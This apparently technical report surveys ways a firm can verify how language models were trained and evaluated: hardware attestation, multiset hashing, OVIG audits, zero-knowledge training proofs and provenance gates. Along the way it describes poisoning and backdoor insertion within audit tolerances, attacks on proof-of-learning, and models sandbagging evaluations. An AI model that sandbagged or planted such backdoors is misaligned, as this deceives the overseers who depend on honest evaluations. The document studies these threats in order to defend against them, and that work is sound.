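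The verifier keeps a list of enclave measurements and the kind of entry that each may support. It therefore rejects claims about training data from an enclave approved only for accuracy scores, even though the enclave's reports are genuine. The firm's deployment rule likewise names a signer for each kind of claim. Adding a new property requires writing a new measurer and getting it approved, but no change to the verifier's software. Someone competent has to read the measurer's script before approving it, because a script that always printed "accuracy 99%" would also produce genuine reports.

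For facts that no script can compute, such as whether customers consented, Laminator accepts an ordinary certificate signed by a trusted party and links it to the hardware reports through the dataset's digest.

In the training tests, the measurements added at most 0.32% to the running time, and producing the hardware signature took about 30 milliseconds or less, whatever the size of the model. But the largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and B has more than 500 times as many. All the work ran on an ordinary processor, and a text classifier with just under 2 million parameters needed about 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews.

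Language models need GPUs, which are outside an SGX enclave. Their datasets may not fit into protected memory, so the training job reads records, usually in random order, from a disk that the host controls. Laminator also does not define fine-tuning, quantization, or conversations in which each answer depends on the earlier ones.

### Definitions for language models

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, address these gaps. Three members of the group had also worked on Laminator. Their prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. For each operation, they define which inputs and outputs the code must hash and how the two are related:

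| Operation | Inputs to hash | Output to hash | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | dataset | processed dataset | P came from D |
| Training | architecture, dataset, settings, tokenizer | trained model | none, since the publisher trained B |
| Weight optimization | model, tokenizer, settings, type of optimization, plus any adapter or dataset | changed model | A came from B and P |
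| Evaluation | model, tokenizer, test set | score | Q reached 0.84 on the approved test |

Further definitions cover statistics about a dataset, a single answer and a whole chat session.

Weight optimization includes fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (removing weights that matter little). Its definition is the most useful one for the firm, which never trains a model from scratch. The definition also requires the settings and the type of optimization, as Liu and Tsai wanted for quantized models.

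The evidence includes a report from the GPU, because otherwise the host could attach an ordinary GPU and alter the weights in its memory. Before the work starts, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key, which ties everything they exchange afterwards to that GPU. The verifier rejects the evidence if an operation needs a GPU and the GPU's report is missing.

The reports form a chain like the firm's provenance records, but a processor, rather than a build service, signs each link.

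The customer who checks these reports may not appear until a year after the training run, so they can't send a challenge during the run. The party that requests the job supplies the challenge instead, and the paper recommends deriving it from a timestamp. For a single answer from a model, a random number with an expiry time is still better. Otherwise the provider could generate many answers and submit only the best one.

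Chantasantitam and colleagues also built a formal model of their protocol and checked it with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. The model's security goals held against an attacker who controls the host and the network. This is good evidence that the message exchange is secure, but the analysis doesn't cover mistakes in the Python code that does the measuring. It also assumes that the hardware works as intended and that nobody attacks it physically, an assumption that TEE.fail made harder to defend.

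### Hashing records in random order

If P fits into protected memory, the job can load it, hash it once and then read the records in any order, because nobody outside can change them in the meantime.

A larger dataset is memory-mapped, meaning it stays on disk and the operating system fetches each record when the job needs it. Hashing the file at the start doesn't help, because the host could supply the correct file for hashing and an altered one for training. The job therefore has to hash each record as it uses it. An ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, so each new random order would give a different result, and the verifier would have nothing to compare it with.

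The solution is a multiset hash, which depends on the records and on how often each one occurs, but not on their order:

```
MSH(M) = product of h(b)^(M_b), over all records b in M
```

M is the collection of records, h(b) is the number that record b is turned into, and M_b is the number of times b occurs in M. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which in the simplest case means dividing each product by a fixed prime and keeping the remainder.

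Take the prime 101 and three records whose hashes are 7, 12 and 20:

```
7 × 12 × 20 = 1680    remainder 64
20 × 7 × 12 = 1680    remainder 64
7 × 12 × 21 = 1764    remainder 47
```

Reading the records in another order still gives 64. If someone alters the third record so that its hash becomes 21, the result is 47. The job needs to keep only the current remainder, so it uses no more memory for a billion records than for three.

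A prime as small as 101 would be useless in practice. Two substitute records with the hashes 15 and 16 would also give 64, because 15 × 16 equals 12 × 20. The prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find substitute records whose hashes multiply to the right value.

If the check ignores order, the host can choose the training order. When the job requests record 2, the host could return record 3, and later return record 2 when the job requests record 3. The job would read every record once and the product would still be 64. C2PA's guidance warns about this kind of attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record together with the index the job requested. After the swap, the job hashes "record 3, requested as 2" and "record 2, requested as 3". These inputs have new hashes, say 33 and 58, and the remainder becomes 66.

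The paper assumes that the job reads every record exactly once. The firm pays for three passes over P, so each record would occur three times and the formula would give the one-pass value cubed. In the toy case, three passes would leave a remainder of 49 and two would leave 56, so a verifier could in principle detect a skipped pass, though the tests didn't include this use. For a job that reads only part of a dataset, the paper suggests a Merkle tree, which needs more work for each record.

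The multiset hash of P also differs from 83bc..., the SHA-256 digest in all of the firm's other records. To link the two, a TEE reads the dataset, computes both values and attests that they belong to the same data. This took 3.65 milliseconds per record in the tests, so the firm's 52,000-record dataset would take a little over three minutes on one processor core.

### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues claim an overhead below 11% for common operations. They calculate overhead as a share of the total running time, measurement included. Readers usually expect a comparison with the time that the job would have taken otherwise, which gives higher figures:

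| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Share of total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution, BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.5% | 74% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
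| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Chat session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |

BookCorpus is a large collection of text from unpublished books, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Any dataset read by an operation in the table was memory-mapped.

The 11% figure uses the same convention as the 42.5%. Even by that convention, the MMLU test and the chat session slightly exceed 11%, although the paper counts both as common operations. The 74% increase for dataset statistics is large enough to matter to anyone planning to process a large corpus. The baseline is a machine already in confidential mode, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

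The relative overhead varies so much because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the job. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes 311 milliseconds per record, so the hash adds less than 1%. Computing an attribute takes less than 4 milliseconds, so the hash adds more than 50%. The group tried a variant based on elliptic curves that cut the measurement overhead by 47%, but its timing depends on the data, which could leak information about a private dataset.

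The fine-tuning test closely resembles the firm's own job, with an 8-billion-parameter model, a LoRA adapter and about 52,000 records. Measurement added less than four minutes to a run of more than four hours. Keeping the dataset in memory, where it took up 85 MB, reduced the added time to about half a minute. The firm should therefore load P into memory and skip the multiset hash.

The publisher of B couldn't use the prototype yet. The group trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The design assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory and leaves training across many machines to future work.

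### Tampering while the code runs

A hardware report covers the image at launch and any digests the running code adds later. If an intruder exploits a flaw in PyTorch during the run, the launch measurement stays the same, and the intruder may be able to change a result before the code hashes it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that keeps a large and a small model in one virtual machine. An attacker diverts a request from the large model to the small one without modifying either model or any code, so the usual evidence doesn't show that the service used the wrong model.

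Their system, EVOLVE, supervises the program while it runs:

1. During compilation, an added step finds the instructions that write to memory and the calls whose destination the program chooses at run time. It reroutes them through a monitor. Writes to a function's local variables are exempt.
2. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it.
3. When a request arrives, the monitor stores the input in a protected area and authorizes one operation, such as "answer with the large model".
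4. While the operation runs, the monitor lets only that operation write to the output area. It blocks any attempt by the program to alter the input or the monitor's own data.
5. At the end, the monitor places the input, the output and an execution status in the hardware report.

The execution status consists of four flags that record whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all memory writes were permitted and whether all calls were permitted. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1.

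The group wrote the monitor's checks in F*, a language in which programmers can prove that a function meets its specification. One proof shows that the monitor reports success only if each flag is exactly 1, so a corrupted flag with the value 2 counts as a failure. The proofs cover these small functions but not the rest of the monitor, and they rely on other tools to translate the functions correctly into machine code.

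The paper mentions attackers who overwrite a model's weights after measurement, but its list of violations doesn't include writing to the weights. Unless the weights are in read-only memory, an attacker could apparently change them and leave all four flags at 1.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on inference, the use of finished models. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case took 3.73 times as long. Each supervised write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that do little computation between writes. Every request was delayed by less than 2 milliseconds.

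These results fall far short of attesting the training of a language model. The largest model occupied 29 MB, about a five-hundredth of B's size. EVOLVE supports only programs that run directly on the firmware, but NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel. The monitor also can't detect memory writes on the GPU, where nearly all of the training would take place. Training on the main processor instead would be too slow, because full training rewrites B's 8 billion parameters at every step, and writing them one at a time through the monitor would take more than an hour. For now, the firm could use EVOLVE for a small component, such as a classifier that routes each request to a model.

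### Attested evaluations

Evaluation is a more practical place for the firm to start, since the job is short and reads a fixed set of questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer who won't disclose a model and an auditor who won't disclose the test. Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer who has seen them can train the model on the answers. The protocol works like this:

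1. The developer and the auditor each check the hardware report of a TEE that runs a published image. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the test or the model can't interfere with the measurements.
3. The TEE releases one overall score, with a report that ties it to the digests of the model, the test code and the questions. The report goes into a transparency log.

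A user can later ask for evidence that an answer came from the model with that score.

The prototype tested a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is very similar to Q. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The 16-bit version produced 202 per second on an ordinary GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave is about 48 times as expensive. They report a cost ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

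Confidential GPUs remove most of this penalty. In the PAL*M tests, Llama-3.1-8B completed MMLU in about eight minutes with the questions held in memory, and measurement accounted for 2.5% of that time.

The protocol can also quantize a model inside a TEE and attest that the quantized version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the original and use the quantized version's score as an approximation. The firm shouldn't accept this substitution. On MMLU, the quantized model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the 16-bit original scored 58.9%, though the two runs also used different context lengths. Liu and Tsai describe models that misbehave in only one of the two forms, so the test has to run on the exact files the firm deploys.

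### The new condition in the gate

The firm's rule currently requires a test report signed by the evaluation service, with a score of at least 0.80. It could replace that line with this:

```
require an attested evaluation of the model in the image:
  processor report:  genuine chip, current firmware,
                     measurement on the list for evaluations
  GPU report:        genuine chip, confidential mode on
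  operation:         evaluation
  model:             digests of all files of Q, tokenizer and
                     chat template included
  test set:          digest on the list of approved tests
                     and not in WITHDRAWN
  challenge:         issued by the firm for this run,
                     within the last 30 days
  score:             0.80 or more
```

The list of measurements for evaluations follows Laminator's design and prevents an image approved for another job from supplying a score. Checking the test set against the withdrawn list would have caught the earlier case in which the firm tested an adapter on questions drawn from a poisoned D.

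The challenge helps expose repeated attempts. If the firm issues a new challenge for each run and keeps a list of them, it can see which challenges have no report and ask what happened.

The PAL*M paper's definition of evaluation doesn't include the test's settings, such as how many worked examples precede each question. The firm should fix these settings in the image, where the measurement covers them, because they can greatly affect the result. Schnabl and colleagues got 58.9% for the 16-bit model on MMLU without worked examples and cite a published score of 66.7% with five.

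If the firm runs its evaluation service on its own machines, the new condition protects it only against its own administrators. The condition is more valuable when the contractor runs the tests, or when a customer has to rely on a score the firm reports for its own product.

### What a passed evaluation doesn't show

An attested score can be too high by chance. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same quantized model in three setups with 500 questions each and got accuracies of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A model whose true accuracy is slightly below the 0.80 threshold will therefore sometimes pass. The firm could reduce this risk by using more questions or setting the threshold a few points above the accuracy it needs.

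The score also depends on how the test code treats answers it can't interpret. Counting them as wrong gives 51.4%, and excluding them gives 57.4%. A TEE would attest either number. Duddu and colleagues make the same point about training with differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. Attestation can confirm that the job ran the method's code, but not that the programmer implemented the method correctly.

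Tests easily miss rare faults. If Q gives a harmful answer to one in every thousand prompts, a test with 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of missing all of them. The model trained on the poisoned D would almost certainly pass too, because the test is unlikely to include the product code that triggers its fault. The report of its score would be accurate even though the test had missed the fault.

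Researchers have shown that language models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations, a behaviour known as sandbagging. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score counts as a pass. Attestation prevents the developer from changing the score afterwards, but it can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is sandbagging.

Finally, a model can score well because its training data contained the test questions. The firm can compare the test set's digest with the inputs in the training report, but this detects only an exact copy of the whole file. A better check would again use property attestation. A measurer could load P and the test set into one TEE, count the questions that appear in both, and attest the count together with the two digests. The contractor wouldn't see the questions, and the auditor wouldn't see P. The count would still miss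 reworded questions.

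## Checking training without trusted hardware

A hardware report on the training of A depends on a key inside the contractor's chip. If the contractor has no confidential machines, or the firm no longer trusts the manufacturer's keys after TEE.fail, the firm needs another way to check that A came from B and P in three passes. It can repeat some or all of the training, ask the contractor for a mathematical proof, or look for traces of B in the finished weights.

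### Why two honest runs differ

The most direct check is to train A again and compare the results, but two honest runs rarely produce the same bytes. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

```
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1    =  1
100,000,000 + (-100,000,000 + 1)   =  0
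```

The 32-bit format can't represent -99,999,999, so the sum in brackets in the second line rounds back to -100,000,000. The order of addition can vary between runs on the same GPU, and different chips and software libraries also group the numbers differently.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the adapter's starting values and to shuffle the records. The firm can remove this source of difference by fixing the random seeds in advance. The rest takes more effort:

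| Source of difference | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values and record order | fix the seeds before training | almost none |
| Library versions | use the same training image, 20fa... | almost none |
| Choice of GPU routines | turn on deterministic options and turn off automatic tuning | often slower training |
| Type of GPU | repeat the run on the same model of chip | fewer machines to choose from |
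| Rounding on different chips | record the rounding decisions and reproduce them | very high |

With the first four remedies in place, the firm has a fair chance of getting identical bytes, and would then only need to compare digests. The last remedy allows different chips, but *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this remedy has 4.75 times the verification overhead of OVIG's own method and needs about 1,149 times as much storage.

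Repeating the whole run takes about as much compute as the original training. That may be acceptable for a job like the firm's. In the PAL*M tests, fine-tuning a model of B's size took 311 milliseconds per record, so three passes over P would take roughly 13 hours on one GPU. But the publisher of B could hardly repeat B's training just to satisfy a customer.

### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, lets a verifier check a training run by repeating only part of it. The contractor saves checkpoints during training, along with the settings and the list of records in each batch. The verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at its end. Since honest runs differ slightly, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights.

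An attacker can exploit that allowance. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite papers from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that attackers can subvert proof-of-learning, which the 2023 paper's title describes as "currently more broken than you think". In general terms, the attacker constructs checkpoints close enough together to pass without doing the declared training. Longer segments make this easier because honest runs drift further apart over more steps, so the verifier has to allow a larger distance.

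Su and colleagues measured the effect with an attack that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the check permits. The attack never succeeded against a simple distance check on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, when the verifier compared every step, but it always succeeded with segments of 2,000 steps. An image classifier was vulnerable in 60% of cases even when the verifier compared every step. They built this version of the check as a baseline for their own method, so these are not results for a complete proof-of-learning system.

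### OVIG

OVIG also repeats segments of the run, but compares gradients instead of weights. It is "optimistic" in the sense that the owner accepts the result by default and audits only a random sample. The protocol works like this:

1. The model's owner publishes the task: the starting model, the data, the seeds, the settings, the number of steps and the length of a segment.
2. The provider trains the model and saves the trainable weights at the end of each segment, with any other state that the training method needs.
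3. The provider puts Merkle roots of these checkpoints and the final model on a blockchain, so it can't change them afterwards.
4. A random draw then selects some of the segments. Each member of a committee repeats them on its own GPU.
5. The member computes the gradient on the same batch of records at both end points, the provider's and its own. For an honest run, the two gradients should be nearly equal.
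6. If a majority of the committee accepts the selected segments, the provider is paid. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of a deposit.

To set the allowed difference, someone first runs a short piece of honest training on several kinds of GPU and notes the largest difference between the gradients for each trainable weight. The limits are the 1st to 100th percentiles of these differences, multiplied by three for safety. A segment passes only if every percentile of its own differences is below the corresponding limit, and the same test applies to relative differences. This catches changes that an overall distance could hide, such as a large change to a few weights.

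Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Before they added the safety factor, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the factor added, they tested four kinds of cheating: dropping one of every ten pieces of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision, and altering the input. The check rejected every altered segment and no honest ones. Without any check, the targeted attack succeeded in 86% of cases on Qwen3-4B, but it never succeeded when it had to stay within OVIG's limits.

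In a separate test, the attackers made Qwen3-4B give all ten of their chosen wrong answers, while its overall accuracy changed by 0.024 percentage points. This supports the earlier warning about relying on evaluations.

### How much of the run to audit

The perfect detection rate applies only to audited segments. At the setting that Su and colleagues recommend, the committee audits 5% of all segments. Even a small sample will probably expose a contractor who skips two of the three passes, because that contractor has to falsify most of the run. But a contractor who plants a backdoor may need to alter very little. In the accuracy test, the attackers changed only 100 of 10,000 steps for each target. If an attacker could fit all the changes into one segment, a 5% audit would miss them 95% of the time.

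The deposit is supposed to make up for this by making cheating unprofitable on average, but the published deposits appear to cover only the saved computing cost. For a run of a million steps with 5% audited, the deposit is $493, which equals about $24 of computing divided by 0.05, plus $6 for the committee. By the paper's formula, a backdoor worth $100,000 to the contractor would require a deposit of about $2.1 million, less the payment for the job. OVIG is therefore much better suited to catching a contractor who skips work to save money than one who has been bribed to insert a backdoor.

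The reported overhead of 14.3% applies to this 5% audit, with a committee of five and segments of 2,000 steps. It excludes calibration, which the owner does once and can reuse. Long segments also reduce storage to about 46 GiB, from 90.6 TiB when the provider saves every step. But the overhead test trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and the million-step run was projected from shorter measurements. Another test, with about 1 billion trainable weights, covered only honest runs.

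The firm could use a simpler version. It owns P and needs to convince only itself, so it can do the audit without a committee or a blockchain. The contractor can send a signed Merkle root of the checkpoints, and the firm can choose the segments after receiving it. With 64 records per batch, three passes over P take 2,438 steps, or 25 segments of up to 100 steps. The odds depend on how many segments the firm repeats:

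| Segments repeated | Chance of missing a contractor who did one pass out of three | Chance of missing one altered segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 25 | none | none |

These odds assume that the check detects every false segment it tests. At this size, repeating all 25 segments is the sensible choice. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so the firm can rent several GPUs and repeat the segments in parallel.

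The firm should use P itself to calibrate the limits. When Su and colleagues calibrated on mathematics problems and then checked training on general instructions, they wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments. At that rate, an honest contractor would have about a 24% chance of failing at least one of 25 checks. Their overhead test used a training method that keeps no internal state between steps. AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, and attacks on such state are outside OVIG's scope.

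OVIG doesn't keep the data private, because whoever repeats a segment needs its records. The firm can still audit its own contractor, but a customer of the firm couldn't audit the training without seeing the support records in P.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a model and a dataset that the trainer has already committed to. Like a digest, a commitment prevents the trainer from later substituting something else, but it also hides the contents. The proof shows that the stated training algorithm, run on the committed dataset, produces the committed model.

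To build the proof, the trainer turns the whole computation into equations over whole numbers in a finite field. One equation might require a new weight to equal the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. The trainer knows values that satisfy all the equations because it did the training. The proof convinces the verifier that such values exist without revealing the records, gradients or intermediate weights.

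This would suit the firm's customer, who wants to know how A was trained but isn't allowed to see P. The verifier also needn't trust the contractor's hardware or the maker of its chips. It must still trust the cryptography, and someone competent has to confirm that the equations describe the intended training, because a proof about the wrong equations would still verify.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

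Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose such proofs for adapters like A. Their system limits the equations for weight updates to the adapter, since the base model's weights don't change. For the firm, it would work as follows:

1. The contractor puts every record of P into a Merkle tree. Each entry also covers the record's source, its licence and the code that preprocessed it.
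2. It writes a policy manifest with the permitted sources, the method for choosing batches, the adapter's structure and all the training settings. A third party can record digests of B, the manifest and the tree before training starts.
3. For each step, the contractor proves that the batch came from the tree and that the update followed the manifest. The proof links the model's digest before the step to its digest afterwards.
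4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into a single short proof, which anyone can check against the recorded digests.

If the batches are public, a shared seed determines them, and the verifier can work out which entries each step used. If they are private, the proof shows only that every record used was in the tree. The manifest can also set quotas, such as a limit of 5% medical records per pass, and the verifier can confirm that the training stayed within them without seeing any records. This check relies on the records' labels, so it would count a medical record labelled "general" as general.

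The proving system uses its own hash functions because SHA-256 takes many equations to express, so the digests in the proof won't match c7e8... or 83bc.... The firm holds both A and P, so it can compute the proof's digests itself and add them to its records.

On a server with two to four large GPUs, proving one training step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Proving took 2.38 times as long when the text length doubled. The final proof was about 4 MB, and a laptop checked it in about 0.2 seconds. Training with whole-number approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

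At those speeds, proving the firm's 2,438 steps would take between 11 and 21 hours. That estimate is probably far too low for B. The experimental setup lists the adapter's size and the batch size of 64, but not the base model's name or size. In the PAL*M tests, just training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 records took about 20 seconds. Given the overheads that other groups report, it would be very surprising if a proof took less time than the work it covers. The formula for proof size also has no term for the frozen weights, although every step must run the records through them. The base model may have been very small, or the proof may cover less of each step than the description suggests. The firm shouldn't plan around these times until someone demonstrates the system on a named model of B's size.

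Because of the approximations, the verifier must also accept small deviations at each step. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee. They report that proofs failed immediately when they altered the learning rate or another setting, but those are large deviations. A contractor who added a small bias at every step, always within the tolerance, would be harder to catch. OVIG's targeted attack tests this kind of cheating.

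### Where "518 to 4,200 times" comes from

Chantasantitam and colleagues argue for trusted hardware partly on the ground that zero-knowledge proofs take 518 to 4,200 times as long as training for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The range comes from Garg and colleagues, who trained a model on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about 1 second. Proving it took 518 seconds, which gives the lower figure. Proving that the data had been committed correctly took another 3,690 seconds, which brings the total to about 4,200. Both figures exclude a preparatory phase that Garg and colleagues did not implement.

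At these ratios, proving a one-hour training run would take between 22 and 175 days. Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic, because the proof requires large whole numbers. Training the same model with those numbers took about 11.5 seconds, and relative to that time, the ratios fall to between 45 and 366. The trainer can also reuse the data checks for other models trained on the same dataset. The tests used a single processor thread and code that the group describes as far from fully optimized.

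Checking the proof took about 26 seconds, much longer than the training itself. The proof's advantage in this experiment was privacy, since a verifier who was allowed to see the data could have saved time by retraining the model.

The ratios don't carry over to A, because a language model needs different equations and newer schemes prove them in different ways. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to deep networks, though Chantasantitam and colleagues cite it as needing minutes for a single training iteration. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues) relies, as its title indicates, on how close the model is to an optimum, and contrasts this approach with protocols that prove the entire training process. Such a proof could take much less computation,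 but it wouldn't show the firm whether its contractor made three passes.

### Inferring lineage from the weights

Repetition and proofs both need the trainer's cooperation. For a model from a public hub, the firm may have only the finished files and a model card that says "trained from scratch". In 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source program that tests whether two models share an origin. According to Help Net Security, it first compares their configurations. If these don't settle the matter, it compares the weights in five ways:

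| Signal | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | geometric relationships between the vectors that represent tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | the lengths of those vectors, which reflect how often words occurred in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | small normalization layers that fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
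| Weight-value cosine | the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

It combines these into a score from 0 to 1. The tokenizer doesn't count towards the score, because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The program classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. The reported rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Help Net Security attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as compressing a 12-layer model into 4 layers. The program found every ordinary derivative, including fine-tuned and quantized models, so it would probably recognise Q as a relative of B.

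The program can also search a database of about 150 base models. It falsely linked one of 56 unrelated pairs, which is too little evidence for a reliable error rate. At that rate, though, comparing an unrelated model with the whole database would produce two or three false matches. Help Net Security reports that the program's first stage treats models with identical architecture specifications as related, but also that models from different companies often share the same building blocks. The firm should therefore look at the weight signals before it accuses anyone of copying.

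A high score is evidence of common ancestry, but it is not an attestation, because nobody has signed a claim that the firm could hold them to. The score doesn't show which model came first, what data went into fine-tuning or how many passes the contractor made. A poisoned copy of B, or the wrong version of B from the same publisher, would probably score as high as a clean copy of the right version. A signed lineage chain, by contrast, identifies the exact parent by digest.

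The score is most useful as evidence against a provenance record. If Q's provenance lists B but the two models score 0.1, the gate should quarantine Q until someone explains the discrepancy. The comparison runs on an ordinary processor, so the firm can run it for every new model.

### Choosing a method for the firm

If the contractor can rent a confidential machine, that is still the cheaper way to check A, since PAL*M's measurements added only 1.4% to a similar job. Otherwise, the firm should fix the seeds, collect the checkpoints and repeat the run on GPUs it controls. Like trusted hardware, these checks would not reveal poisoned records in D.

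| Method | What the firm must trust | Cost | Largest model shown | What it can gate today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | its own machines and a fair tolerance, unless the bytes match | about one more training run | no fixed limit, but cost grows with the model | short fine-tuning jobs such as A |
| Proof-of-learning | a distance limit that attackers have exploited | storage, plus the repeated segments | Qwen3-4B, in the baseline test by Su and colleagues | nothing on its own |
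| OVIG | calibrated limits, a random draw, an honest majority and a sufficient deposit | 14.3% with 5% audited, plus calibration | Qwen3-4B, mostly with about 25 million trainable weights | a trial check for skipped work |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | the cryptography, the equations and the tolerances | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | base model not named | nothing for a model of B's size |
| Proof by Garg and colleagues | the cryptography and the equations | 518 to 4,200 times the training time, without preparation | logistic regression with 1,024 features | small classifiers, if privacy justifies the cost |
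| Model Provenance Kit | Cisco's signals and threshold | a comparison on an ordinary processor | database includes models of more than 70 billion parameters | quarantine when the weights contradict the declared base |

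## Testing the gate and judging whether it is enough

If the firm's gate hasn't refused anything for six months, every model may have been good, or the gate may be admitting everything. An assessor can't tell which from the configuration alone, because it can look complete even when the policy doesn't cover one registry or namespace. The assessor therefore has to submit artifacts with known faults and count how many running services the gate actually covers. How much coverage is enough depends on the harm each service could do if its model were bad.

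### Artifacts that the gate must refuse

Each test starts from a good release and breaks one thing. If an image with altered weights also has an old scan report, the gate may reject it because of the report, and the tester won't learn whether the gate detects altered weights.

| Test | How to prepare it | Where it should fail | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | change one byte of Q's weights file and keep the old signature | signature check before packaging | file name, signed digest 9f2c..., digest found |
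| Wrong signer | replace the release statement for I with one from a personal account | promotion gate | identity found, identity required |
| Missing link | hide the training record for A | promotion gate | digest c7e8... and the type of record missing |
| Stale approval | use a release statement that is 91 days old | promotion gate, and again at admission | signing date, 90-day limit |
| Weights swapped after admission | start the service, replace Q on its storage volume, then make the server crash | check at loading | pod, expected digest, digest found, time |

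The stale approval also needs a test at admission, because the admission controller relies on a short statement that the image once passed the promotion gate. If that statement has no expiry date, an image promoted in January can still start in December. The swap test will probably expose a gate that checks weights only in an init container, which doesn't run again after a crash.

The tester should make only harmless changes and work in an isolated namespace that has the production policies, because the cluster will run the altered model if the test fails.

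A gate that refused everything would pass all five tests, so the set also needs good artifacts that the gate must admit:

- the current I, with its complete chain
- the prepared fallback version, with fresh reports
- an image whose release statement is 89 days old
- an image that the firm has re-signed with a new key
- an image built on an adapter from a training run that crashed and resumed from a recorded checkpoint

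### What each decision should leave behind

For every test scenario, Tan and colleagues plan to note which checks fired, what evidence went into the audit record and whether the gate allowed, quarantined or blocked the artifact. For the missing link, the record might read:

```
artifact:    I, sha256 6d47...
rule:        version 14, sha256 a90e...
checks:      release statement   pass
             lineage             fail: no training record for A c7e8...
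             test report         pass
decision:    quarantine
next step:   restore the record from the store, or train A again
             on the build service
```

Quarantine counts as a refusal here, since the image doesn't run. The tester should check the reason as well as the decision, because a refusal for the wrong reason fails the test.

The rule's digest lets an assessor repeat an old decision. Sun and Evans list reproducible promotion decisions among the results of their pipeline at Dell. At the firm, an assessor could pick 20 old records, rerun the same rule on the same evidence and check whether the decisions match. The gate also needs to write a record whenever it admits an artifact, because otherwise nobody can later distinguish an admitted image from one that bypassed the gate.

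### What 60 refusals prove

Even if the gate refuses all 60 tampered artifacts that the firm prepares, its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the gate misses a share p of such artifacts, the chance that it refuses 60 in a row is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 tests without a miss.

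The calculation treats the 60 artifacts as a random sample from a larger population of tampered artifacts. Software usually gives the same answer to the same input, so flipping the same byte 60 times amounts to one test. The firm should vary the file, the model, the namespace and the way the artifact reaches the cluster.

Even a varied set of tests supports a claim only about tests of that kind, and real attacks may differ. An attacker who finds one namespace without the right label will get through every time, whatever the average miss rate. None of the 60 tests would resemble the TanStack attack, which left valid records. The firm can add a few such cases to see what happens, but it should report them separately and expect the gate to admit them.

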